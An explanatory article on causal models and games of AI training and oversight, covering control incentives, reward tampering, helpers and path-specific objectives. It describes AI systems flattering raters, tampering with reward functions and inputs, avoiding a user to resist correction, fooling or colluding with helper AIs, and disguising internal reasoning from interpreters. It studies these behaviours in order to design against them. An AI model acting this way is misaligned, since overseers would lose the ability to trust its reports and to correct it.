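# Causal game models of AI training, oversight and manipulation

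## How a causal game represents an AI system and its overseer

A causal game is a mathematical model of several decision-makers who affect one another through a shared set of causes and effects. Researchers in AI safety use causal games, and simpler diagrams with a single decision-maker, to study AI systems that learn from feedback, meaning the ratings, approval or reward signals that steer their training. The feedback comes from an overseer, the person or system that rates, rewards, questions or can stop the AI system. The AI system can usually earn better feedback either by doing its task better or by influencing the overseer, for instance through flattery or by hiding its mistakes. A causal model represents these routes explicitly, so researchers can calculate which would earn better feedback before training the system.

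To illustrate the definitions, suppose an AI assistant can write either a plain or a flattering report for a human rater. The plain report is accurate but does nothing for the rater's mood, while the flattering one pleases the rater but gets the facts wrong. Let S be accuracy and Z be the rater's goodwill, so the plain report has S = 1 and Z = 0, and the flattering report has S = 0 and Z = 1. The rating is R = S + 2Z, which is 1 for the plain report and 2 for the flattering one. The assistant's designer cares only about S. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple and are not evidence about real raters.

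### Structural causal models

The basic object is the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed and which Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, restate for the study of AI systems. The modeller picks the variables to describe and gives each one a function. The function computes the variable's value from its direct causes, or parents, and from a noise term that stands for everything the modeller left out:

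V = f(parents of V, noise of V)

The noise terms are independent, and the arrows from parents to children never form a loop. The functions determine every other variable from the noise, so a probability distribution over the noise gives one over the whole model. In the example, the kind of report is the parent of both S and Z, which are the parents of R.

Pearl's do-operation represents a change from outside. Applying do(Z = 1) replaces the function for Z with the constant 1 and leaves every other function alone. This is different from observing that Z is 1. Suppose the assistant picks its report by tossing a fair coin. A bystander who sees a delighted rater can infer that the report was flattering, so S is 0 and R is 2. But if a colleague has bought the rater a good lunch, making Z equal 1 whatever the report, the rater's good mood gives no information about the report. Accuracy is still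 1/2 on average, and the average rating is 2.5.

Counterfactual questions go a step further because they start from something that actually happened. Suppose the rating also includes a random mood M, so that R = S + 2Z + M, and a plain report received 1.5. We want to know what a flattering report would have received. Pearl's procedure first uses the observation to update the noise (here M must have been 0.5), then applies the do-operation (setting the report to "flattering"), and finally computes the result in the altered model, which is 2.5. *Causality and Strategic Reasoning* (Fox, 2024) describes the three levels of Pearl's hierarchy as seeing, doing and imagining. Each level requires more knowledge than the one below it, and counterfactuals, at the top, require the functions themselves as well as the arrows and probabilities.

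Knowing the functions also lets us nest one hypothetical inside another. The main example in *Agent Incentives* is a recommender system whose posts affect both a user's opinions and the user's clicks. We can ask how often the user would click on a default post if they held the opinions that some other post would have produced. For the report (with M dropped again), we can likewise ask what rating a plain report would earn if the rater had the goodwill that a flattering report would have created. The answer is 1 + 2 = 3, a rating that neither report actually earns. Subtracting the 1 that the plain report earns anyway leaves 2, which is the effect of flattery through goodwill alone.

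### The rater as part of the environment

Modellers add a decision-maker with a goal to a causal graph by sorting its nodes into three types. Squares are decisions, diamonds are utilities (the quantities the agent tries to maximise), and circles are everything else. The result is called a causal influence diagram. An arrow into a square is an information link, which shows what the agent knows when it decides.

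Every node except a decision node comes with a function. The agent supplies the function for a decision node, which is called its policy. A policy determines what the agent does given what it observes, with some private noise in case the agent randomises. Once a policy is added, every node has a function, so the diagram is an ordinary structural causal model in which do-operations and counterfactuals work as before. An optimal policy maximises the expected sum of the agent's utilities.

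In this form, the report example has one square, the choice of report, with arrows to the circles S and Z, and arrows from both of these to the diamond R. No arrow enters the square because the assistant observes nothing before choosing. The rater has no node, but the functions for Z and R represent the rater's character. The function for Z includes how readily flattery produces goodwill, and the weight 2 in the function for R is how much goodwill counts. The optimal policy is to flatter, since 2 is more than 1, and the designer gets S = 0. The assistant's best rating depends on its influence over Z, which is roughly what researchers call a control incentive.

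In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) treat the human in the same way when they diagram reward modelling, in which an AI system learns what to aim for from human feedback. In their diagram, a fixed process generates the feedback from the system's past behaviour and from human preferences that the system cannot see. They acknowledge that the agent's utility in such a diagram is "a kind of fiction", because after training the policy is frozen and receives no reward. The diagram is useful to the extent that the system keeps acting as if it were pursuing the reward it had in training, which is an empirical question.

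### The rater as a second player

The weight stays at 2 whatever the assistant does. A real rater might notice that flattering reports tend to be wrong and start checking them. To allow for this, the modeller gives the rater a square and a diamond too.

The rater now decides, before opening the report, whether to check it or skim it. A rater who skims gives the old rating, S + 2Z. A rater who checks ignores the flattery and gives R = S. The rater's employer pays 2 for every accurate report that the rater confirms by checking. The effort of checking reduces the rater's utility by 1, and skimming leaves it at 0. In the graph, the rater's square has arrows to R and to a new diamond for the rater's own utility, and S also has an arrow to that diamond. No arrow joins the two squares, because neither player sees the other's choice. The payoffs are as follows.

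| | Rater checks | Rater skims |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain report** | assistant 1, rater 1 | assistant 1, rater 0 |
| **Flattering report** | assistant 0, rater −1 | assistant 2, rater 0 |

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) defines a structural causal game as a structural causal model that lacks functions for its decisions and whose decisions and utilities belong to several agents. Once every agent has chosen a policy, the game becomes an ordinary structural causal model, as it does with one agent.

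The assistant no longer has a single optimal policy, because which policy is best depends on what the other players do. For example, it does best to flatter a rater who skims, but to be plain with one who checks. A policy is a best response if it does at least as well as any other given the other players' policies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which each policy is a best response to the others.

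The report game has three equilibria. In the first, the assistant writes plain reports, the rater checks them, and accuracy is 1. In the second, the assistant flatters, the rater skims, and accuracy is 0; the rater and the designer both get a payoff of 0. In the third, both players choose by tossing a fair coin, and accuracy is 1/2 on average. The game's graph, functions and payoffs are the same in all three cases, so narrowing down the predicted accuracy requires a further reason to expect one equilibrium over another.

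Hammond and colleagues define the answer to a question about a game as a set, with one entry for each equilibrium consistent with what has been observed. In their running example of a job market, a worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy and decides whether to go to university. A firm sees only the worker's education and decides whether to hire. The game has three kinds of equilibrium, worth 5, 4 and 3.5 to the worker. Observing that the worker went to university rules out the equilibrium in which nobody goes, and the expected payoff is then either 4 or 3.5.

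An extra information link can never hurt a single agent, because the agent is free to ignore it. Hammond and colleagues point out that in a game, the link can hurt the player who receives it if the other players know about it. Suppose the rater in the report game can see whether a report is flattering before deciding whether to check it. Checking a plain report gives the rater 1, checking a flattering one gives −1, and not checking gives 0, so the rater checks only plain reports. The assistant anticipates this and expects a rating of 1 for a plain report and 2 for a flattering one, so it flatters. The rater ends up with 0, whereas without this information the game had at least one equilibrium in which the rater got 1.

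Even then, "write plain reports" and "always check" remain a Nash equilibrium, but it depends on the rater's threat to check a flattering report. If such a report arrived, the rater would have no reason to check it. Game theorists rule out such equilibria with a condition called subgame perfection, which requires policies to be best responses in every self-contained part of the game.

### Mechanism variables

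No arrow joins the assistant's square to the rater's in the two-player graph, even though the assistant's best policy depends on the rater's policy. Hammond and colleagues show this dependence by giving every variable an extra parent, called a mechanism variable, which represents how that variable gets its value. For a decision, the mechanism variable is the agent's policy. For any other variable, it is the rule or probabilities that determine the value, such as the weight that a skimming rater puts on goodwill.

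Arrows between mechanism variables show what each agent must take into account when choosing a policy. In the report game, an arrow runs from the rater's policy to the assistant's, and another runs back. These arrows form a loop, which ordinary causal models don't allow, and the loop gives rise to the multiple equilibria. The rater's pay needs no arrow to the assistant's policy, because an assistant that knows what the rater will do doesn't also need to know why. A graphical test identifies which of these arrows are necessary. Agents need not be perfectly rational, because the modeller states the rule by which each agent picks its policy. That rule may be to play a best response or something laxer, such as settling for a policy within a small margin of the best.

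Mechanism variables are needed to distinguish outside changes that the agents know about before choosing their policies from changes they don't know about. If the agents know, they adapt, and the modeller must solve the altered game again. If they don't, they keep their old policies and only the consequences change. For example, suppose that in equilibrium the assistant flatters and the rater skims, and the designer then orders the rater to check everything. If the order is public, the assistant switches to plain reports and accuracy rises to 1. If it is secret, the assistant keeps flattering, its rating falls to 0, and accuracy stays at 0. For a machine-learning system, the public order corresponds roughly to further training under the new rating rule, and the secret order to a change in the overseer's habits after training has ended.

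Agents can also adapt to a change in ways that defeat its purpose. Hammond and colleagues modelled a proposal by Britain's financial regulator to stop home insurers from charging new and existing customers different prices. In their deliberately simplified model, the insurers respond by charging new customers more. Renewal prices also rise, from £244 to either £250 or £288, and the average customer ends up worse off. Customers gain only if the regulator also removes the cost of switching. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) later covered cases where some agents know of a change and others do not.

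Counterfactuals are harder in a game than in a model without players. Suppose a flattering report got a rating of 2, and we want to know what would have happened under a different rating rule that everybody knew about. The altered game may have several equilibria, and observations from the actual game may not determine which one the players would have reached. Hammond and colleagues mostly recompute every policy from scratch, but they also describe an alternative that keeps as many of the actual policies as the change allows.

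### From influence diagrams to causal games

Decision analysts began using influence diagrams in the 1970s to represent a single person's choice. In *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, Koller and Milch (2001) divided the decisions and utilities among several agents, mainly for computational purposes. They used the graph to work out when one decision has to take account of the policy at another, which let them break large games into smaller ones that a computer can solve in sequence. The arrows between chance variables did not have to represent causation, so the diagrams could not in general be used to predict the effects of an outside change.

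Work on AI incentives developed the causal side of these models and mostly left out the other players. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) dealt with settings in which one agent takes a single action. It also argued that an incentive to control a variable should count only where the agent can influence that variable. *Agent Incentives* (2021) combined the diagrams with structural causal models, a hybrid that the statistician Philip Dawid first proposed in 2002. It too covered only one decision, but that decision can be the choice of a whole policy for a long task. In the same year, Hammond, Fox and colleagues returned to games with several players in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, and their 2023 paper combined the two lines of work.

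That paper describes existing work on incentives as "limited to the single-agent, single-decision setting". It expresses hope that causal games will change this, but warns that the extension would be "by no means trivial". Newer extensions still tend to begin with one agent. For example, *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) adds constraints on decisions and processes that repeat over time, and leaves games with several agents to future work.

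Many causal models of oversight are therefore not games between an AI system and its overseer, even when they have several players. The 2019 paper on safety frameworks has an example of each kind. In its diagram of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a scheme in which a machine infers a person's goals by watching what the person does, the human makes decisions and shares the machine's utility. In its diagram of debate, where two AI systems argue and a user picks the winner, the AI systems are the two players, and the user's judgement is a variable that determines their rewards. The user can judge wrongly, and a debater can gain reward from the error, but the user has no policy to revise in response.

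## When an AI system gains by influencing its feedback

In the report example, the assistant's best choice is to flatter the rater, which earns a rating of 2. To find out how much of this rating depends on goodwill, we can keep the flattering report but give the rater the goodwill that a plain report would have produced. Accuracy S is still 0 and goodwill Z is now 0, so the rating S + 2Z falls to 0. Because of this drop, the assistant has a control incentive on goodwill.

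### The definition

The general definition comes from Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*. Everitt and colleagues later adopted it in *Agent Incentives* under the longer name "instrumental control incentive". Consider an agent with one decision and total utility U, and let X be some other variable. Write X_d for the value that X would take if the agent chose the action d. The agent has a control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, there is some situation it could face and some alternative action d for which

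E[U when X takes the value X_d] ≠ E[U]

The agent follows its optimal policy on both sides. On the left, X takes the value it would have if the agent had chosen d, but the agent's actual action affects everything else as usual. In the report example, X is goodwill, d is the plain report, and the left and right sides are 0 and 2, respectively.

Under this definition, an agent has a control incentive on X only if it would benefit from controlling X and is able to do so. A chess program would benefit if its opponent resigned immediately, but it has no control incentive on the resignation if no move can bring it about. An influence that doesn't affect the agent's utility doesn't count either. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, warns that such side effects can still be harmful. For example, a recommender system may pick persuasive videos only because its users already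 want to click on them, and the videos may then change the users' preferences.

Because the definition uses an inequality sign, it also covers effects that lower the rating. If the flattering report were as accurate as a plain one, its rating would rise from 2 to 3, so the assistant also has a control incentive on accuracy. Carey compares the control incentive with a narrower notion of intent. In one version, an agent intends to influence X if, without that influence, its chosen policy would do no better than a policy it rejected. Flattery would earn 0 without its effect on goodwill, which is less than the 1 that a plain report earns, so the assistant intends to influence goodwill. It doesn't intend the inaccuracy, because flattery would still earn more than a plain report, 3 instead of 1, without its effect on accuracy.

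### The graphical criterion

These calculations use the functions for S, Z and R, but designers of an AI system often know what affects what without knowing by how much. Everitt and colleagues proved a result that uses only the arrows. A diagram with one decision admits a control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility. "Admits" means that at least one choice of functions and probabilities fits the arrows and gives the agent the incentive.

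A missing path rules the incentive out. If no path runs from the decision to X, then X has the same value whatever the agent does, so replacing X with X_d changes nothing. If no path runs from X to a utility, the replacement may change X, but the utility stays the same. The other half of the proof needs only one example for each graph that has a path, and Carey gives a simple one. The decision is 0 or 1, each variable along the path copies the one before it, and everything else is 0. The agent chooses 1 and gets a utility of 1. If X instead takes the value it would have had under the decision 0, that 0 passes down the path and the utility is 0.

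So if there is no path, there is no incentive, whatever the functions are. But a path doesn't guarantee an incentive, because an arrow only means that one variable can depend on another. If the rating were S + 0 × Z, the modeller could still draw the arrow from goodwill to the rating, but the assistant would gain nothing from goodwill.

Showing that an incentive is present requires assumptions about the sizes of the rewards involved. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers an agent that can rewire its own reward, and assumes that the rewired reward is larger than any the agent could earn honestly. Under that assumption, an optimal agent rewires its reward whenever it can.

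Designers can also use the criterion to redesign a system. In the recommender example from *Agent Incentives*, a path runs from the choice of posts through the user's later opinions to clicks. The designer can cut this path by rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions. The system then has no control incentive on the later opinions, but it still has a reason to show posts that the original user would like. This works only if the model accurately predicts what the original user would click. A model trained on users whom earlier posts had already changed would reintroduce the influence. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how each post would do on its own. Path-specific objectives generalize this idea.

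When an agent makes several decisions, an incentive at one of them can depend on its policy at the others. In Carey's example, a lock opens on the digits 9, 9. If the agent enters 9 first, it has a control incentive on the second digit. If it enters 8 first, the lock stays shut whatever the second digit is, so the incentive disappears. The modeller can still rule out an incentive at one decision by treating the others as ordinary variables. If no path then runs through X, no policy at the other decisions can create the incentive. *MONA* (2025) uses this criterion to compare a short-sighted agent with an ordinary one.

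### Tampering with the reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) is the most detailed application of these ideas to training. A reinforcement learning agent chooses actions to maximise the reward it receives over time. This reward may differ from the intended reward, which would encourage the task its designer has in mind. An agent tampers when it inappropriately influences the process that produces its reward. Exploiting a badly written reward function without interfering with that process is a separate problem, which protection against tampering doesn't solve.

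An agent can tamper in three places:

- **The reward function.** This is usually a program on a nearby computer. A bug in some versions of a Super Mario game lets players run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score.
- **The people or data that train the reward function.** For example, an agent that receives updates from its manufacturer might forge one. Everitt and colleagues count this as tampering with the reward function, because it changes what the agent ends up maximising.
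- **The inputs to the reward function.** A self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving.

When an AI system's reward depends on a person's judgement, using flattery to change how that person judges is comparable to altering the reward function, and hiding mistakes from them is comparable to corrupting the function's inputs.

The paper's running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. One setting determines whether each diamond there adds or subtracts a point, and another does the same for rocks. The designer wants diamonds, but the initial settings reward rocks. A human user in the grid corrects both settings if the agent passes them. The agent can also flip the settings itself by stepping on two special tiles. A standard agent makes rocks and diamonds each worth a point, then collects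 both. In the diagram, a path runs from the agent's early actions through the later reward function to its reward.

#### Optimising the current reward function

One remedy is for the agent to judge every imagined future by its current reward function, an idea Everitt and colleagues trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. This removes the arrow from later reward functions to the reward the agent is maximising now. The agent then gains nothing by changing tomorrow's settings to make both rocks and diamonds valuable, because it scores tomorrow's outcomes by today's settings.

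The agent's later actions will follow whatever reward function it has by then. If the agent foresees this, it can still gain by influencing that function, because its present action affects the later reward function, which affects its later actions and therefore how well the future scores under the current function. This gives the agent a reason to keep its reward function as it is. In the grid, it doesn't tamper to raise its reward, but it resists correction by avoiding the user and goes on gathering rocks.

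An agent can instead plan as though its current reward function would guide all its later actions, which removes the remaining path. In the grid, this agent gathers diamonds and neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles.

The guarantee for this second agent depends on the assumptions that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions and that the reward depends on the state of the world, not on later reward functions. For the agent that foresees changes, the reward function must also carry no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise the agent might alter the function just to learn something from the user's reaction.

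The assumption that the reward function affects the world only through the agent is hard to satisfy when people monitor the system. It fails if an overseer inspects the reward function and treats the system differently because of what they find. Everitt and colleagues give the related example of an agent that changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.

Ignoring future changes also causes practical problems. The agent may push rocks into the goal area and later have to push them out again. It has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents, and it doesn't prepare for corrections it could have predicted. Its objective is also hypothetical, because it assumes the agent will control later actions even though a different reward function may guide them. This can restrict how developers train the agent. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking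 Mitigation in RL* (2026) turns the idea of optimising the current objective into a practical method for agents that learn to estimate future reward.

#### Learning a reward that the agent cannot influence

A second approach, used in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, lets the agent plan for corrections without resisting them. The agent treats feedback as evidence about what the user wants, and its reward depends directly on what the user wants, so the causal diagram has no arrow from feedback to reward. Researchers call this kind of learning uninfluenceable, because none of the agent's actions change what it expects to conclude about the user's goals.

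Every remaining path from the feedback to the reward goes through the agent's own later actions. The agent gains from feedback only by learning from it, so its only incentive is to make the feedback more informative. In the grid, an agent that knows the user's correction is trustworthy goes to the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds.

This result requires versions of the same three assumptions, applied to the feedback. The designer must also tell the agent how feedback relates to the user's goals, because the agent never observes those goals and so cannot learn the relationship from experience. Feedback that the agent has already corrupted doesn't fit the assumption, made by some designers, that people pursue their goals more or less rationally. If the designer gets the relationship wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. An agent that wants more information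 can also cause harm, for example by forcibly interrogating the user.

#### Using a counterfactual reward

The designer can avoid specifying that relationship by choosing a safe policy that hardly affects the user. The agent predicts which reward function the user would have produced if the agent had followed the safe policy, then maximises that reward in the actual world. This removes the arrow from the actual reward function to the agent's reward. If the safe policy in the grid is to go to the user and stay there, the agent predicts that the user would reward diamonds and gathers them without needing to visit the user.

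The method needs the three original assumptions. It also requires the user's feedback to work the same way in the actual and hypothetical worlds, so that the agent can apply what it learns about the user's responses to the hypothetical case. However, the agent may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under the safe policy, such as a response to an unforeseen problem revealed by the agent's own unusual behaviour. As with direct learning, the agent may still seek information by undesirable means, and the method can require a lot of computation.

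Decoupled approval is another attempt to stop an agent's actions from corrupting their own feedback. The agent gets feedback on an action chosen separately from the one it takes.

#### Protecting the inputs

None of these methods stops an agent from feeding false observations to a correct reward function. In a second version of the grid, the reward depends only on the four squares that the agent's camera shows. The agent can in effect tape small pictures of diamonds to the lens, and it gets the most reward by covering the whole view with them and then walking to the goal area.

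An agent has less incentive to tamper in this way when it relies on the same camera to navigate. That deterrent disappears if the agent and the reward function have separate sensors. The situation is similar when an overseer judges an AI system from its reports, because the system can falsify them without losing any information itself.

A reward based on the agent's beliefs about the world would remove the arrow from the camera image to the reward. The agent knows that it taped up a picture, so its belief about the number of diamonds stays the same. But the reward function must measure those beliefs accurately, or the agent can gain by entering states that the function mismeasures. The agent must also ignore the effects of future changes to how it forms beliefs, for the same reason that it must ignore the effects of future changes to its reward function.

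In theory, the reward function could instead depend on the whole history of actions and observations and give reward only for the correct sequence. Everitt and colleagues concede that such a function has little practical use if it rewards just one policy, since it would be easier to program that policy directly.

Unlike locks and encryption, all these designs work without relying on the agent being too weak to break in. If their assumptions hold, a more capable agent has no more reason to tamper than a less capable one. However, the designs don't fix a bad reward function. If the current function rewards gathering rocks, an agent that optimises it will gather rocks until somebody corrects the function.

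### Helpers and interpreters

Many proposals for supervising capable AI systems try to improve the overseer's judgement rather than replace it. In scalable oversight, a helper AI advises the overseer on what feedback to give. Suppose a helper checks each report and warns the rater of any errors it finds, and that a warned rater gives goodwill a weight of only 0.5. A flattering report now gets a warning and a rating of 0.5, while a plain report still gets 1, so the assistant writes plain reports.

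The path from the report through goodwill to the rating remains, however, so the criterion still admits a control incentive on goodwill. With these numbers the incentive is present, because a plain report would earn 3 instead of 1 if the rater had the goodwill of a flattered rater and had received no warning. The helper also adds a path from the report through the warning to the rating, so the graph admits a control incentive on the warning too. That incentive isn't present yet, because a plain report creates no goodwill for a warning to discount, so its rating would be 1 with or without a warning.

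If the assistant can also write a flattering, inaccurate report whose errors the helper misses, that report gets no warning and earns 2, more than either alternative. If the helper had issued the warning that the ordinary flattering report triggers, the rating would have been 0.5, so the assistant now has a control incentive on the warning. The arrows are the same as before, so this incentive comes from the assistant's added ability to fool the helper. An AI system may acquire this kind of ability as it becomes more capable than its helper. It is an open question whether weaker systems can reliably help supervise stronger ones.

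These calculations treat the helper as part of the environment. If it is an agent with its own goals, it may prefer to cooperate with the system it is supposed to criticise. Scalable oversight relies on the helper benefiting when it finds faults and the other system benefiting when its work has none. But depending on the goals training has actually given them, both might do better by misleading the overseer together.

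Rewarding each system only for its immediate results doesn't necessarily prevent this. In standard game theory, a helper takes the other system's policy as given and exposes the errors if doing so increases its reward. But some decision theories recommend choosing a whole policy while accounting for how other agents' policies depend on it. A helper that reasons this way might see that a policy of staying silent would lead the other system to cooperate in return. In a causal game, this influence runs between the mechanism variables for the two policies and doesn't appear as a path from one action to another. More generally, Carey points out that single-agent criteria can wrongly rule out an incentive when other players observe a policy and respond to it strategically.

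Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network is computing, which could let an overseer penalise a plan to deceive before the system carries it out. In a causal diagram, the network's internal activity affects both its behaviour and the interpreter's reading, and the overseer bases the feedback on both. The path from behaviour through the overseer to the feedback remains. If the internal activity counts as the decision, another path runs from it through the interpreter's reading to the feedback. The criterion then allows a control incentive on the reading, and the system may gain by disguising its internal reasoning.

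To choose whether a system's internal activity or its visible behaviour should be modelled as the decision, a modeller can ask what would change if developers retrained the system under a different feedback rule. Retraining would change how the network produces its internal activity, but not how that activity turns into behaviour. On this test, the internal activity is the decision and the behaviour is its consequence, though it might seem more natural to treat the behaviour as the decision.

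The choice of what to count as the agent can determine which incentives the diagram shows. Carey gives the example of a Q-learner, a system that estimates the long-run reward from each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the whole system is the agent and the reward is its utility, it has a control incentive on the future state of the world. If the agent is only the part that picks the highest estimate, its effect on the future state is a side effect. The diagram then no longer shows the incentive, even though the machine is physically the same and can do the same damage.

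The path through the interpreter exists only if the reading affects the feedback. If the overseer used the reading only as a check, and it affected nothing that the system's utility depends on, the system would have no control incentive on the reading. But the overseer could then no longer use the reading to train the system out of deceptive plans.

### Presence and strength

An overseer can train a system only by responding to its behaviour, so a path runs from the behaviour through any useful overseer to the feedback. The criterion therefore flags good and bad overseers alike. The incentive to mislead remains after adding a helper, but this doesn't show that the helper was useless.

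The report example shows that an assistant can have a control incentive without acting on it. If there is no helper and the rater puts a weight w on goodwill, the rating is S + wZ. A plain report earns 1 and a flattering report earns w. The assistant has a control incentive on goodwill whenever w is above 0, because goodwill would then add to the rating of either report. But it prefers to flatter only if w is above 1, and is indifferent at 1. Reducing w from 2 to 0.1 switches the assistant from flattering reports to plain ones but doesn't change the result of the criterion.

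Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in *Agent Incentives* that their results cannot compare the strength of different incentives. Carey adds that nobody has established how often an incentive is present when the graph allows one. He suggests that a mathematical argument might show that it is rarely absent, since exceptions are also rare for a similar question about statistical dependence. Such a result would make the graphical criterion a better guide to whether an incentive is present, but not to whether it is strong enough to change what a system does.

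Carey's remedy is to start from the safety problem and use incentive concepts only where they help, rather than develop a concept first and then look for uses. His example is getting AI systems to explain their decisions. A first analysis could identify which observations and internal weights an optimal agent's decision would respond to. A fuller one would measure how much each influences the decision and examine whether the system can report its reasons at all, a question that has little to do with incentives.

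The strength of a control incentive is hard to measure. In the report example, the effect is the difference between 2 and 0, where 0 is the rating that a rater with the goodwill produced by a plain report would give a flattering one. No experiment can show the same rater both reports under the same conditions and combine the results. Carey concludes that researchers will have to either add assumptions that let them estimate such quantities from data or find definitions of incentives that are easier to test.

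## Path-specific objectives as a way to avoid manipulation

The assistant has an incentive to win goodwill because goodwill raises its rating. Instead of teaching raters to ignore goodwill, designers could change which part of the rating the assistant gets credit for. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes training an agent only on the effects its actions have through chosen causal paths. In the report example, the assistant would get credit for the rating it earns through accuracy but not through goodwill.

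The proposal follows closely from the definition of a control incentive. Everitt and colleagues note that this incentive corresponds to what Pearl calls a "natural indirect effect", such as the effect that flattery has only through goodwill. An objective that excludes this effect gives the agent no reason to control the variable (here, goodwill).

### Delicate states

Farquhar and colleagues split the state of the world into two parts. Designers know how to write a reward for the robust part, S. The delicate part, Z, is subtle, meaning a reward for it is hard to specify, and manipulable, meaning deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. One example they give is a person's political beliefs. In the report example, accuracy is robust and the rater's goodwill is delicate.

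A state can be subtle because nobody can justify a ranking of its values, as with political views, or because the designers don't trust themselves to write the ranking down. Sometimes the ranking is clear but a reward would be unenforceable. If Z is the program that computes the reward, an agent that alters the program can also delete the penalty for altering it. A reward can also create legal problems, since a trading system rewarded for moving an asset's price may be committing market manipulation. Finally, designers may want to keep roles separate, as when judges apply the law without regard to political consequences.

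Leaving a delicate state out of the reward doesn't solve the problem, as the recommender that earns reward only for clicks has already shown.

Removing the motive to influence a delicate state makes the system safe only if the state is also stable, meaning that behaviour not aimed at it is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which comes apart easily if someone presses the right spots but survives random fumbling and even use as a mallet. They give a similar example from computer security, where making users type out a command before a program deletes their files protects against accidents but not attackers. Path-specific objectives suit states that an agent could damage deliberately but probably wouldn't damage by accident.

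### Counting only some causal paths

Pearl defined path-specific effects in 2001. To calculate one, we choose an action a, a default action ā to compare it with, and a set of arrows to keep. Every variable keeps its usual function, but the function's inputs depend on the arrows. Along a kept arrow, it receives the value that the parent takes when the agent does a, and along every other arrow, the value that the parent would have had under ā. The path-specific effect is the resulting utility minus the utility under ā.

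If we cut the arrow from the report to goodwill, with the plain report as the default, the flattering report lowers accuracy to 0 but leaves goodwill at 0, its value under the plain report. The rating is then 0 instead of 1, so the effect of flattery through accuracy is −1. Cutting the arrow to accuracy instead gives the effect through goodwill, which is 2 as before. The two effects add up to the total effect of 1, but only because this rating is a simple sum.

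Under a path-specific objective, the agent maximises a path-specific effect on its total utility. When the agent will act many times, Farquhar and colleagues consider one action at a time and assume that the agent will afterwards follow the policy it currently expects to follow. They then cut every arrow from the agent's actions and the robust state into the later delicate states. Cutting only the arrows from the actions would leave an indirect path through the robust state. For example, an accurate report might expose a colleague's mistake, which might change the rater's mood.

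With these arrows cut, they prove that the objective takes a simple form:

objective for a = U(a, Z_ā) − U(ā)

The first term is the utility of taking action a while the delicate state takes the value Z_ā it would have had under the default. The second term is the same for every action, so the agent can ignore it. The natural distribution is the probability distribution of Z_ā.

In the report example, Z_ā is 0, so the first term is S + 2 × 0, which is 1 for a plain report and 0 for a flattering one. The assistant writes the plain report, although flattery would have earned a higher actual rating. Farquhar and colleagues accept this kind of loss in reward because the method is for cases where the reward leaves out something the designers care about.

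The modified model has no directed path from the action to Z, so the graphical criterion rules out a control incentive on Z. It still has arrows from Z to the reward and to the agent's later decisions, so a recommender can still see what its users like and respond to it.

The proof concerns an agent that is optimal for the modified model. In the real world, the report still affects the rater's mood, but the method changes the agent's reason for acting. Farquhar and colleagues describe the result as an agent that doesn't intend to affect the delicate state.

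Path-specific objectives had several forerunners. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed agents that maximise a quantity while ignoring their effect on it through some channel, though mostly for single decisions. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2017) applied path-specific effects to the choice of medical treatments. Two remedies for tampering, frozen models of a user's preferences and counterfactual reward functions, are special cases of path-specific objectives that differ in how they fill in Z.

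### Influence as a side effect

Suppose the assistant can also write a vivid report, which contains twice as much accurate information as the plain one and delights the rater (S = 2, Z = 1). With the plain report as the default, the vivid report scores 2 + 2 × 0 = 2, more than either alternative, so the assistant writes it. The rater's goodwill then rises to 1, as it would have after flattery. The assistant wasn't aiming for this, since it would have made the same choice if the vivid report had no effect on the rater's goodwill.

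Whether the side effect matters depends on how the rater's goodwill affects later oversight. If the goodwill fades quickly, the designer gets a better report without weakening oversight. But if a delighted rater stops reading carefully, the vivid report has weakened oversight as much as flattery would have. The path-specific objective scores both cases the same, so the designer needs separate evidence that the rater's goodwill is stable.

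Farquhar and colleagues give a more worrying example, in which the content that most interests a user, given their existing worldview, also happens to radicalise them. An agent whose only objective is to interest the user will then reliably radicalise them, even though it has no incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues call such results "incentivized side-effects" and leave them to future work.

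They think stability is a reasonable assumption for things designers can isolate, such as the program that implements a reward function, and things that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences. They concede that stability is hard to prove. One bad outcome from ordinary behaviour can show that a state is unstable, but no state that is open to manipulation can be stable under every possible behaviour. Stability therefore has to be assessed empirically and as a matter of degree. They argue that political beliefs are stable because most people can think critically when influences pull them in many directions. That seems less reassuring for an assistant that one person consults all day than for one newspaper among many.

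### The barging example

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. A person stands on the short path beside a river, and the person's position is the delicate state. The agent can take the long path, try the short one, or barge the person into the river.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| **Long path** | reward 1, end | reward 1, end |
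| **Short path** | nothing happens | reward 10, end |
| **Barge** | person falls in, reward 0 | nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short path, for a total reward of 10. To measure what the designers want, Farquhar and colleagues calculate a corrected score that subtracts 11 for barging, which gives this agent −1. The example is meant to represent cases where the designers wouldn't know what to penalise, although in a setting this simple they could put the penalty in the reward.

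The path-specific agent evaluates its options as though the person will stay where they are now. The short path is worth nothing while the person is on it, and under that assumption barging can't make it worth more. The agent therefore takes the long path and gets 1 on both scores.

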